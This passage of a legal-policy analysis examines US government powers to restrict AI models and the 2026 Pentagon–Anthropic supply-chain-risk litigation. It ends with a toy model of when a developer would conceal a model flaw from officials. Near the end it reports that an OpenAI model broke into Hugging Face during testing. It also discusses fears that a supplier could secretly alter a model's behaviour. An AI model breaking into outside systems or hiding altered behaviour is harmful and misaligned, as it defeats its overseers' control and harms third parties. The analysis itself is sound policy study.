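The power applies only to technology that the government has identified through a process involving several agencies. That process must consider how a control would affect the technology's development in the United States and must include a period for public comment. The letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo asks whether the department went through that process before it restricted the models and, if not, what basis it claimed for bypassing it.

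Kessler's defence, according to S&P Global, was that "is informed" letters, unlike licences, do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That may be true, but somebody must still have identified the technology. The government could point out that Commerce asked for public comments in 2018 on a list of emerging technologies that included artificial intelligence. It would then have to argue that such a broad heading was enough to identify two models released eight years later.

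The other provision has no such condition. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* lets the bureau require a licence for specific exports if there is an "unacceptable risk" that the item will reach military intelligence services. The rule names Belarus, Burma, Cambodia, China, Russia and Venezuela, and also covers countries such as Iran and North Korea.

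Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS a factual basis for seeing such a risk, but knew of no precedent for a licence requirement that covered every foreigner in the world. The government can defend the breadth by arguing that access could be diverted. A Russian intelligence officer could use an account opened by a friend in Toronto, and Anthropic could not reliably check anyone's nationality. But the rule refers to "specific exports". If the mere possibility of a go-between were enough, BIS could use a rule about a few hostile intelligence services to control sales to everyone abroad.

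The choice of rule also mattered for licences. BIS reviews applications under that rule with a presumption of denial, which makes sense for a shipment to Russian military intelligence. The same presumption would make the licence requirement almost a ban for the paralegal in Toronto.

Both provisions apply only to exports, re-exports and transfers. Another part of the Act might have avoided that difficulty. It lets the president control what Americans do in relation to foreign military intelligence services, wherever they do it. An order forbidding Anthropic to serve those organisations would not have depended on whether a chatbot's answer is an export. But it would not have covered ordinary foreign customers and would have done little to keep out a spy using a false name.

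### The lawsuit that ended without a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that makes legal software, sued the government in Washington on 23 June. The company, which has some employees in Canada, told the court that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and had built its platform around the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that the company asked the judge to cancel the order, arguing that the order went beyond both the export control statute and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act.

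Legion dropped the case after Lutnick lifted the controls. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* quotes Legion's lawyer, Diana Shutzer, as saying the case had been about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". Anthropic never sued over the June order. The law firm HSF Kramer suggested that cooperating may get a company a faster and better result than suing.

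That may be good advice for one company, but it leaves the law unsettled for the rest. An order that lasts 18 days will usually end before a court can decide a difficult question about it. The government lifted the controls but kept its claim that it had the power to impose them. Neither the next developer to receive such a letter nor the official who signs it will have a judgment to rely on.

### The Defense Production Act

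The Defense Production Act, which Congress passed in 1950 at the start of the Korean War, lets the president allocate materials, services and facilities and require companies to put defence orders ahead of other customers' orders. Amodei said in February that the Pentagon had threatened to use the Act to make Anthropic drop its limits on military use of Claude. He found this hard to reconcile with the simultaneous threat to label the company a security risk.

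The Act would be an awkward way to take a dangerous model away from the public. A president might try to allocate all of a developer's computing capacity to the government, leaving none for customers. But before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market, the president must find that the material is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the government cannot otherwise meet its needs without seriously disrupting the market. The scarcity requirement fits poorly with officials' concern in June, which was that too many people could use Fable 5.

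The government may also be unable to use the Act to force a developer to build a different product. Commerce's regulations let a company reject a priority order for something it does not supply, or from a buyer who will not accept its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could have argued that a Claude without its usual restrictions was a product it did not sell. The government could have replied that it wanted the same model under a different contract.

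The Act's powers to gather information would be more useful in an emergency. Biden relied on them for his program to collect developers' safety test results. In principle, officials could have used them in June to demand Anthropic's records about the jailbreak, which might have settled some disputed facts. Most of the Act lapses on a set date unless Congress renews it, so officials also have to check that it is in force.

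### The International Emergency Economic Powers Act

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act would avoid some of the trouble with the word "export", because it covers transactions in property in which foreigners have an interest. The Treasury has used it to ban some cloud services for Russia, according to the Harvard Law Review essay. A Treasury order against selling model access to a Chinese company would therefore have a clearer precedent than Lutnick's letter had.

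The president would still have needed a suitable emergency. The essay considers one declared in 2019 over foreign adversaries' exploitation of weaknesses in American communications technology. It fits poorly because the order that declared it targeted technology coming into the United States. A new emergency could be declared quickly, but the declaration would have to describe a threat that came largely from abroad. A fault in an American model would meet that requirement only if foreigners were likely to exploit it.

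The Act also exempts "informational materials", such as publications, films and photographs. In 2020 two federal judges blocked restrictions that President Trump had imposed under the Act on TikTok, a Chinese-owned video app, in part because of this exemption. A developer could argue that a model's answers are informational materials, and Legion made a similar argument in its complaint. But the Treasury has read the exemption as covering material that already exists, and a model's answer doesn't exist until someone asks the question. The TikTok cases also differ because they concerned videos people had made to share with one another.

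Using export controls instead may not avoid the exemption, because the 2018 export statute bars officials from controlling items that the emergency powers act exempts. The Harvard essay, by contrast, describes the exemption as a limit that export regulations lack. The exemption does not cover some material controlled under older export laws, and it is unclear how that exception applies to an AI model.

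In February 2026 the Supreme Court narrowed the president's powers under the Act. In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, six of the nine justices held that the power to "regulate" imports did not include a power to tax them, which ended the tariffs President Trump had imposed under the Act. The ruling is only a partial guide to AI, because the Act also expressly lets the president "prevent or prohibit" transactions, and a ban on foreign access to a model looks much more like a prohibition than a tax.

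Chief Justice John Roberts and two of his colleagues added that they would expect Congress to speak clearly before delegating a power of such economic importance. That reasoning could matter more than the result, because a developer could make the same argument about a power to switch off a product with hundreds of millions of users. The government would answer that the other justices in the majority did not rely on that argument, and that a restriction on foreign intelligence services is closer to what Congress had in mind than a tariff on almost every country.

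### Procurement exclusion

The government can also stop buying from a company it distrusts. In principle, this needs the least justification, since any customer may change suppliers, but federal law limits how officials can blacklist a supplier. Stopping purchases protects government systems, but the model stays on sale to everyone else, so it doesn't prevent criminals or foreign spies from using it.

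Officials can try to extend an exclusion beyond the government's own purchases. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), President Trump and Defense Secretary Hegseth barred defence contractors from any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. Such a ban affects dealings between private companies, so it needs more authority than a decision about what the government buys. Judges have disagreed about the actions against Anthropic, partly because those actions involved two different procurement statutes.

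### Why Congress's position matters

When no statute clearly permits an order, a president may fall back on the constitutional powers of the office. The leading case is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). During the Korean War, President Truman told his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three. Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the majority and wrote separately, sorting presidential actions by what Congress had done:

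- If Congress has authorised an action, expressly or by implication, the president's power is at its greatest.
- If Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", where the outcome may depend on events.
- If the action conflicts with what Congress wants, the president's power is at its lowest, and can rest only on constitutional powers that Congress cannot take away.

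Truman's seizure fell into the last group. Congress had provided other ways to deal with strikes, and in 1947 it had considered and rejected a power to seize factories.

In the government's view, the June order belongs in the first group, because Congress gave the executive broad power over technology exports and expressly provided for letters to individual companies. If remote access is not an export, that authorisation does not cover the order. The order might then fall into the zone of twilight, since Congress had not voted against controls on AI models and one chamber had voted to allow something similar. Presidents also have some power of their own over military intelligence and foreign affairs, which Truman could not easily claim over a domestic steel strike.

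Opponents could argue for the last group by pointing to limits in the export statute. Congress wrote that officials should use export controls only after "full consideration of the impact on the economy", and only as far as necessary. It also wanted the system to be transparent and predictable, and warned that controls work less well on items that foreigners can easily get elsewhere. Commerce issued its order in a private letter the day after Amazon's warning, which is hard to reconcile with some of those aims. But Congress also listed flexibility in the face of new threats and the ability to stop unapproved transfers "swiftly" among its aims. A court would probably hesitate to overturn an order for balancing these aims badly, particularly since Congress restricted judicial review.

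An official who wants an order to survive should therefore look for the statute that fits the danger most closely, even if another would allow more. A narrow order with clear authority from Congress is more likely to survive than a sweeping one that depends on the president's own powers.

### Control through chokepoints

J. Benton Heath, a law professor, thinks the administration prefers powers that let it avoid rulemaking and courts. Heath's *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State*, published in Just Security four days before the June order, borrows the idea of a chokepoint from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. A chokepoint is a place in a network that others have to pass through, such as a payment system or a supplier of advanced chips. A government that controls one can decide who gets through, which lets it reward allies, punish opponents and set lasting rules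 without writing a regulation that anyone can comment on or challenge.

The executive order of 2 June set up a voluntary scheme for reviewing models. Developers would give the government a model 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", a term the order left undefined. Heath noticed that the order set no limit on how long access could stay restricted to those partners. Large developers might accept this because it would give them official approval and put smaller rivals at a disadvantage. Heath argued that the administration could not have imposed a compulsory licensing scheme without a statute, so it had to make a voluntary one attractive.

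Events that month supported much of this. GPT-5.6 and the restored Mythos 5 both went first to government-approved partners. Asked in July what would make the next developer cooperate, Kessler said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary route. The threat of export controls made the voluntary scheme harder to refuse. Heath's account of an alliance between the White House and leading developers fits OpenAI better than Anthropic, but Heath did expect the same methods to be used to punish opponents.

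The administration's defenders can reply that a president facing a new danger has to use the laws that exist. Congress had passed no statute on dangerous AI models. *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* similarly suggested that Commerce might have only one-off private orders available unless the government was willing to consider broader safety rules. Mayer Brown likewise described the department as using the tools it had and noted that more tailored controls could follow.

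This is a good defence of using export law on 12 June, but a weaker one of keeping the process private afterwards, because existing export law also allows public rules. Mayer Brown pointed out that BIS could identify the technical features that worry it and publish a control in a holding category for newly controlled items, so that every developer would know the threshold. BIS would still have to show that what it was controlling was an export. When Representative Keith Self, a Republican, raised the agency's preference for enforcement over policy, Kessler answered that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security".

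### The powers compared

| Power | What triggers it | What it allows | Procedure | Review | Main difficulty with an AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls | A national security or foreign policy risk from an export | Licence requirements for exports and deemed exports | A letter to one company can take effect immediately; controls on emerging technology need an interagency process with public comment | Very limited; courts can hear claims that officials broke the Constitution or clearly exceeded the statute | Remote use may not be an export |
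| Defense Production Act: orders and allocation | A national defence need | Priority for government orders; allocation of materials, services and facilities | Direct orders to companies; general rules normally need 30 days for comment | Courts, usually with deference | Its purpose is to obtain products, not withdraw them |
| Defense Production Act: information | A need for information to carry out the Act | Demands for records and testimony | A regulation, subpoena or other demand | Courts, if a company resists | It cannot stop a model by itself |
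| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared emergency over an unusual threat that comes largely from abroad | Blocking transactions and property in which foreigners have an interest | Declaration, reports to Congress and yearly renewal | Courts, usually with deference; Congress can end the emergency, subject to a veto | The exemption for informational materials, and little power over purely domestic use |
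| Procurement exclusion | A finding that a supplier is a risk | Keeping the supplier out of government contracts | Depends on the procurement statute | Federal courts | The model stays on sale to everyone else |
| The president's constitutional powers alone | The president's own judgement | Uncertain, and least where Congress has objected | None that applies generally | Courts, using Jackson's categories | A domestic commercial product is far from the president's military and diplomatic powers |

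## Giving notice, reasons and a hearing

Even when a statute permits an order, officials owe the company a fair procedure. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids the federal government from taking anyone's "life, liberty, or property, without due process of law", and it protects companies as well as people. In 2026, two courts disagreed about how much procedure the Pentagon owed Anthropic before excluding it.

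### How much procedure, and when

American judges usually decide how much procedure is due with a test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits after reviewing his file, and he argued that they should have held a hearing first. The Supreme Court ruled against him, partly because the decision depended mainly on doctors' written reports, and partly because he could recover the missed payments if he won later. The justices weighed:

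- the private interest that the government's action affects;
- the risk of a mistake under the procedure officials used, and how far extra safeguards would reduce it;
- the government's interest, including the cost and delay of more procedure.

For an AI developer, the risk of a mistake will often matter most. A hearing is valuable when the company knows something officials don't, as a developer usually does about its own model. It adds much less when both sides agree on the facts and disagree only about how much risk to accept.

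Officials must normally hold a hearing before they act. Courts let them postpone it if serious harm is likely in the meantime, or if a warning would defeat the purpose of acting. In *North American Cold Storage v. Chicago* (1908), the Supreme Court allowed city inspectors to seize and destroy rotten food without a prior hearing, since the owner could sue afterwards. Officials can also freeze a suspected terrorist group's money before a hearing, because notice would give the group time to move it. A threat to national security doesn't automatically meet either condition, since a serious threat may not be urgent.

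A company must also show that it lost something the Constitution protects, and nobody has a right to keep the government as a customer. But under the "stigma-plus" doctrine, reputational damage counts if it comes with a loss of legal rights. The Supreme Court considered such a case in *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), where a law let officials publicly post the names of excessive drinkers and banned selling them liquor. A company that officials label a security risk and bar from federal contracts is in a similar position.

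### When some of the evidence is secret

Much of the law on secret evidence comes from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. The State Department had listed an Iranian exile group as a foreign terrorist organisation without warning it. In *National Council of Resistance of Iran v. Department of State* (2001), the court ruled that officials should have notified the group, shown it the unclassified evidence and let it reply at least in writing, unless they could show a particular need to act without notice. The department could keep its classified evidence secret, and the listing stayed in force while officials repeated the process.

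The court applied the same minimum to a business in *Ralls v. Committee on Foreign Investment* (2014). President Obama had ordered Ralls, an American company with Chinese owners, to sell wind farm projects it had bought near a Navy training area in Oregon. Ralls had been able to make its case to officials, but the court held that they should also have shown the company the unclassified evidence against it.

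On 18 August 2026, a federal appeals court decided *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*. The Pentagon had put Hesai, a Chinese maker of laser sensors, on a public list of Chinese military companies, which made it ineligible for certain federal contracts and financial assistance. Nine days later, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California relied heavily on the ruling. It summarized the ruling as holding that Hesai had lost reputation and legal status, so the Pentagon had to give it notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply before listing it. A general appeal to national security did not excuse the Pentagon's failure to do so. The appeals court also refused to presume that an earlier reply would have had no effect.

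These rights are modest. None of the three rulings entitled a company or group to see classified evidence, and Hesai stayed on the list after it won. The rights are also easy for the government to respect, since an official can usually meet the minimum within days by sending a letter and a folder of unclassified documents and setting a deadline for the reply.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

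The Pentagon had used Claude since 2024. It had granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for defence users allowed offensive hacking and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but forbade the mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without human involvement. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it could rely only on the contract to enforce these limits.

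In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of its limits on Claude's use. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth objected to any supplier having a veto over military operations, and many people who dislike his conduct would agree that elected leaders and the law should decide what the armed forces do. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who negotiated for the Pentagon, later said that Anthropic's leaders had expected officials to call them in real time for an exception to the limits. Chief executive Dario Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing laws were written without AI's surveillance capabilities in mind. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers.

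Both sides stayed polite in their private emails but also argued in public. In January Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon AI contract, and Amodei published an essay calling for firm limits on AI surveillance and weapons.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns understandable and said nothing about its models being insecure. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the new clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and keep it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits.

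The government can best explain making two such different threats by arguing that a military dependent on a product it can't control has reason either to take control of it or to get rid of it. But that argument is about dependence, and officials went on to allege something closer to sabotage.

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. He called Anthropic a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". In a post about an hour later, Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance and betrayal" and said the decision was final. He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and forbade military contractors, suppliers and partners to conduct "any commercial activity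 with Anthropic".

The analysis came afterwards, in a four-page risk memo by Michael dated the following Monday, 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March under section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Anthropic received notice the next day, 4 March. Michael emailed Amodei that morning about a revised contract, writing "I think we are very close here." In its brief to the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic (2026) stated that it did not receive the determination itself until 19 March, ten days after it had sued.

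### Judge Lin's ruling

In California, Anthropic challenged the two social media orders and the section 3252 designation. Judge Rita Lin blocked all three in March, and on 27 August she ruled for the company on most of its claims.

**Retaliation.** The First Amendment bars officials from punishing people for protected speech. Anthropic had to show that its public criticism was a substantial motive for the measures, and the government could then defend itself by proving it would have taken them anyway. Lin found the motive in the officials' own words, citing the two posts and Michael's complaint in the memo that Anthropic had behaved in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

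The government answered that Anthropic had campaigned on AI safety for years without consequences, and that officials acted only when the company refused the contract term. This is a strong point. Michael's memo also lists four developments as raising the risk, and only one concerns publicity. The others are Anthropic's terms, the approval role it had supposedly demanded, and an executive's question to a contractor about Claude's use in a military operation. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to that use.

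Lin rejected the defence partly because the same limits had been in force for two years, during which the Pentagon had praised Claude and recorded no supply chain concern. The government had also told her it feared that Anthropic might secretly alter a future model whatever the contract said. If that was the fear, she reasoned, Anthropic could not have avoided the designation by signing. The government could reply that the refusal was evidence of how the company might behave later, but it would then have to explain why an open refusal, with an offer to help find a replacement, suggested that Anthropic would secretly sabotage its product.

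Lin found that the measures, imposed without a prior hearing, damaged Anthropic's reputation and took away its right to compete for federal work. The company estimated that they could cost it billions of dollars in 2026. When Lin assessed the risk of error, she found that officials had already made a mistake.

Michael had warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. Anthropic could easily have corrected this. It hands over a finished model that runs on systems Anthropic cannot access. The model doesn't change by itself, and Anthropic can't patch it like ordinary software. To change it, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before use. The government offered no evidence against this account and stopped defending Michael's claim.

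Its lawyers relied instead on the risk that Anthropic might hide something in a future version of Claude. Lin replied that the Pentagon decides when to install a new version, so it had time to ask the company first. The urgency is also hard to see because the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude during a phase-out of up to six months. Officials could fairly say they couldn't replace it overnight, and that stopping new work at once limited their exposure. They would still need to explain why giving a few days' notice would have been dangerous.

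**Procedural errors.** Section 3252 lets the Pentagon skip the usual steps for barring a contractor, but Congress and the Pentagon had put other checks in their place. Lin found that officials failed three of them:

- Hegseth had to determine in writing that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available. He signed a sentence to that effect, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered any.
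- He had to discuss those measures in his notices to congressional committees. He sent six identical letters without such a discussion.
- Pentagon rules called for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while he was negotiating with the company. He explained that his office had taken over AI assessments in a reorganisation, but did not say that the rule had changed.

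According to Lin, the government admitted making procedural errors but called them harmless. She disagreed, because Hegseth might have changed his mind if he had known more.

Lin concluded that the official reason appeared to be a pretext. Officials wrote the risk memo one business day after Hegseth had ordered the result. Michael said under oath on 17 March that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, then dropped the claim a week later. His friendly email of 4 March is hard to reconcile with a memo from two days earlier that called the company an unacceptable threat. Lin also cited the government's later cooperation with Anthropic on Mythos, which is weaker evidence because a government can distrust a supplier and still want to understand its most powerful model.

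Section 3252 concerns the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, "maliciously introduce unwanted function" or otherwise subvert it. Lin read this as covering hidden attacks, and saw no connection between such attacks and a supplier openly insisting on its terms.

The government conceded in court that no statute supported the ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, but Hegseth never withdrew it. Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”* records the Justice Department's assurance that contractors could keep using Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, though a contractor that had read only Hegseth's post would have believed it could not.

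In *Hesai* and the Iranian case, the judges had found only procedural faults and left the listings in place. Lin found the designation wrong in substance as well as procedure, so she cancelled it. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier. She rejected Anthropic's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers, a claim she thought the company had barely argued.

### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

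Hickey (2026) explains in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination* that challenges under the 2018 act must be filed in the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of notice, so Anthropic had to bring a second case there. In April the court refused to suspend the exclusion while the case proceeded. It weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage the military's supply of AI during an active conflict (quoted in Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

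The three judges reacted differently at the hearing in May. Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the exclusion "a spectacular overreach by the department", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

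The D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Rao joined it, and Judge Henderson dissented.

**What counts as a supply chain risk.** Under the 2018 act, "supply chain risk" covers the risk that any person may sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" the product so as to deny or disrupt its use. According to *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic in court, the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. On this reading a supplier needs no bad motive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over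 Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes Katsas's summary that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it."

This made the mistake in Michael's memo matter much less. Anthropic said that it had no remote kill switch. The majority answered that Anthropic could still shape Claude's behaviour when it trained each new version, and that the Pentagon could not use AI systems "trapped in amber". If that is right, officials had named the wrong mechanism for a risk that did exist.

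**Deference.** Judges who defer to an agency ask whether the evidence could reasonably support its decision, not whether they would have made it themselves. The majority thought national security assessments deserved more deference than most, and found "ample support" for this one. It also accepted that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" instead of investigating every main contractor's every use of Claude. Lin had quoted the Supreme Court's warning that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role".

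Deference to officials makes most sense for predictions, such as how a supplier might behave under pressure in a war, because nobody can test them and officials answer to the public if they are wrong. The case for deference is much weaker on how a finished model works, because an engineer can check that. The majority's main argument concerned future versions of the model, where officials have a better claim to deference.

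Anthropic complained that the Pentagon had claimed urgency to avoid giving advance notice. The majority held that any error was harmless because Anthropic could not show that an earlier chance to respond would have helped. The Pentagon had sent its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic had replied, and Hegseth had refused on 3 June to reconsider. The majority also rejected the constitutional claim, holding that the need to move quickly justified hearing from Anthropic only after the exclusion.

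This makes some practical sense. Law&Crime reported that Katsas had wondered in May what sending the case back would achieve if Hegseth could start the process again and return to the same court. But the reasoning on harmless error gives officials an incentive not to change their minds. If an official can make up for a missing hearing by holding one later and rejecting everything the company says, skipping the first hearing will always count as harmless when the official refuses to reconsider. Anthropic also waited 11 weeks for an answer from someone who had already said publicly that his decision was final.

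The majority agreed that the Constitution protects Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety, but found that this advocacy had not caused the exclusion. According to Bot Mutiny, the majority held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic because the company had rejected a clause that officials considered essential.

Henderson's dissent addressed only the meaning of the act. Judges often interpret a general word at the end of a list by the specific words before it. Because "manipulate" follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce", she thought it covered only deliberate, deceptive subversion, and she found support for this in the act's history. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would face the same choice between agreeing to the secretary's demands and risking a designation. In her view, Congress had not meant the act to cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its terms.

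The majority's reading still has some force after the dissent, because a commander whose system refuses an order in battle is no better off if the supplier meant well. But a customer who dislikes a product's terms can normally buy another one without calling the seller a security risk. The Pentagon answered that its own purchasing decisions would not keep Claude out of its contractors' work. That explains why it wanted a wider power, though Lin noted that Michael's memo did not mention the problem and that ordinary procurement rules already restrict some subcontractors.

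Fifteen groups or individuals filed briefs supporting Anthropic, including a group of 149 former judges and Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who later analysed the June order. One person, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. The imbalance is evidence that lawyers and industry were alarmed, but it is not evidence of what Congress meant by "manipulate".

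### How both rulings can stand

The two courts interpreted different statutes. Section 3252 covers only an adversary who subverts a system, while the 2018 act covers any person who manipulates a product. According to Bot Mutiny, the D.C. Circuit had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under Section 3252's narrower definition. It held only that those conclusions did not control the 2018 act, under which Congress had assigned all challenges to the D.C. Circuit.

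The cases also covered different measures. Only Lin ruled on Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic. The Pentagon may therefore keep Claude out of its systems, including when contractors supply it, but Lin's ruling stops agencies from carrying out Trump's wider order. Contractors may still deal with Anthropic in their other business.

The courts reached opposite constitutional conclusions about much the same events. Lin found that officials had punished speech and had no urgent reason to skip a hearing, while the D.C. Circuit found that they had responded to a contract dispute and needed to move quickly. Both judgments can stand because they concern separate legal actions, and a trial court in California follows the Ninth Circuit's precedents rather than the D.C. Circuit's. The D.C. Circuit's view matters more for future exclusions under the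 2018 act because no other appeals court hears those challenges. An official who sends the unclassified evidence before acting would meet either court's requirements for notice.

Neither dispute is over. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Kevin Frazier (2026), who had also warned against premature emergency powers, contrasted the majority's reliance on a dictionary with Congress's description of the threat.

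As of 20 November, the full court had not decided whether to take the case. Morse (2026) predicted that day, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, that it probably would, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings for the executive. In California, the government had appealed against Lin's March injunction, but both sides had agreed to pause that appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled.

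### A checklist for officials

In the cases from the Iranian group to Hesai, the government had to give the affected party at least notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply in writing. An official with secret evidence should first check how much of it has to stay secret. In the Pentagon case, the government later filed its entire administrative record on the court's public docket, so it could have shown Anthropic all of it before it acted.

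The checklist goes beyond the legal minimum in several places, mostly to prevent mistakes like those in the Pentagon case.

**Notice**

1. Put the order in one document that names the products, the legal power, what the company must do, when the order starts and when it ends. State whether it affects customers and contractors. Officials should not announce anything wider on social media.
2. Send the notice before acting. If that is too dangerous, a named official should record what harm is likely during the delay, and why even a deadline of a day or two would be too long.

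**Reasons**

3. Describe the suspected fault precisely enough for the company's engineers to confirm or refute it. Officials can often do this without revealing how they learned of it.
4. Hand over all the unclassified evidence, with an unclassified summary of the rest. Show the classified part to company staff who have security clearance, if the source can bear it. They should include an engineer, because a lawyer is unlikely to know whether anyone can switch a model off remotely.
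5. List the narrower measures that officials considered and explain why each would fail.
6. State what the company could do to have the order lifted. If it can do nothing, say so.

**Hearing**

7. Set a deadline for a written reply, and answer the company's main points in writing.
8. Give the decision on the reply to someone who neither negotiated with the company nor announced the original order.
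9. If nobody at the company can see the decisive evidence, ask a technical body outside the department that wants the order to test the claim. A judge should be able to read both the evidence and the test results in private.
10. If the order has to come first, put the date of the hearing in it, and let the order lapse if officials miss that date.

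## Estimating the effect on AI developers

Written reasons for an order are useful to more companies than the one that receives it, because they show other developers what to avoid. In June the government published almost none, so other developers had to guess what had brought the order on. Depending on their guess, they might:

- tell officials about fewer weaknesses, or look for fewer;
- criticise officials less;
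- seek informal clearance before each release;
- avoid government contracts;
- cooperate more and repair faults faster, to escape the same treatment.

Fears about these changes are much easier to find than examples of them. For example, a lobbyist's prediction that companies will stop selling to the government does not show that any have stopped.

### When a developer would hide a flaw

Suppose a developer finds a flaw in its own model and has to decide whether to tell the government. All the numbers in this example are invented:

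- *r*, the chance that a report leads officials to shut the model down, is 0.10.
- *S*, the cost of a shutdown to the company, is $500 million.
- *d*, the chance that someone discovers the flaw and the concealment, is 0.05.
- *F*, what discovery would cost the company in penalties, lost customers and lost sales, is $600 million.
- *B*, the value of the government's help with the flaw, is $10 million.

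A company that cares only about money reports the flaw if

*r·S* < *d·F* + *B*.

Reporting the flaw has an expected cost of $50 million. Concealing it has an expected cost of $30 million and loses the $10 million of help, for a total of $40 million, so the company conceals it. If *r* is only 0.05, the expected cost of reporting falls to $25 million and the company reports the flaw. The table shows the effect of changing one number at a time.

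| Change to the example | Cost of reporting | Cost of concealing, including lost help | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $50m | $40m | Conceal |
| A report leads to a shutdown 5% of the time | $25m | $40m | Report |
| A narrower order costs the company $300m | $30m | $40m | Report |
| The chance of discovery rises to 7% | $50m | $52m | Report |
| Discovery costs the company $1.2bn | $50m | $70m | Report |
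| Officials offer no help | $50m | $30m | Conceal |

In the original example, the company's choice changes when *r* passes 8%. With only one such order on record, nobody can tell whether *r* is 5% or 10%, so a rumour or an official's angry post could determine what the company chooses.

The value of *r* also depends on what developers think officials are punishing. David Sacks said the government acted because Anthropic refused to fix a fault or withdraw the model. A developer that believes him will think it has little to fear if it reports a flaw and starts fixing it. But the Anthropic source described a 90-minute deadline and a caller who gave no details. A developer that believes the source may expect to lose its model however well it behaves. The same order could therefore make one developer more open and another more secretive.

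Developers would probably stop reporting minor flaws first, because the government's help with them is worth little. If Anthropic was right that the June flaw was minor, then reporting even a minor flaw risks a shutdown.

The model leaves out legal duties, conscience and employees who might leak. It also assumes the company already knows about the flaw, although a frightened company could test less. In June, Anthropic could not have kept the flaw from officials, because Amazon found it and told them. Outside testing like Amazon's raises *d*, unless developers respond by letting fewer outsiders test their models.

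### What developers have disclosed since June

In July OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into Hugging Face during testing, as Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China*. This serious admission came a few weeks after the order against Anthropic, but it is a weak test of whether fear of such orders discourages disclosure. Hugging Face might have traced the break-in itself, and the model predicts that even a frightened company will disclose what others are likely to discover. A better test would be whether a developer discloses a flaw that only it knows about.

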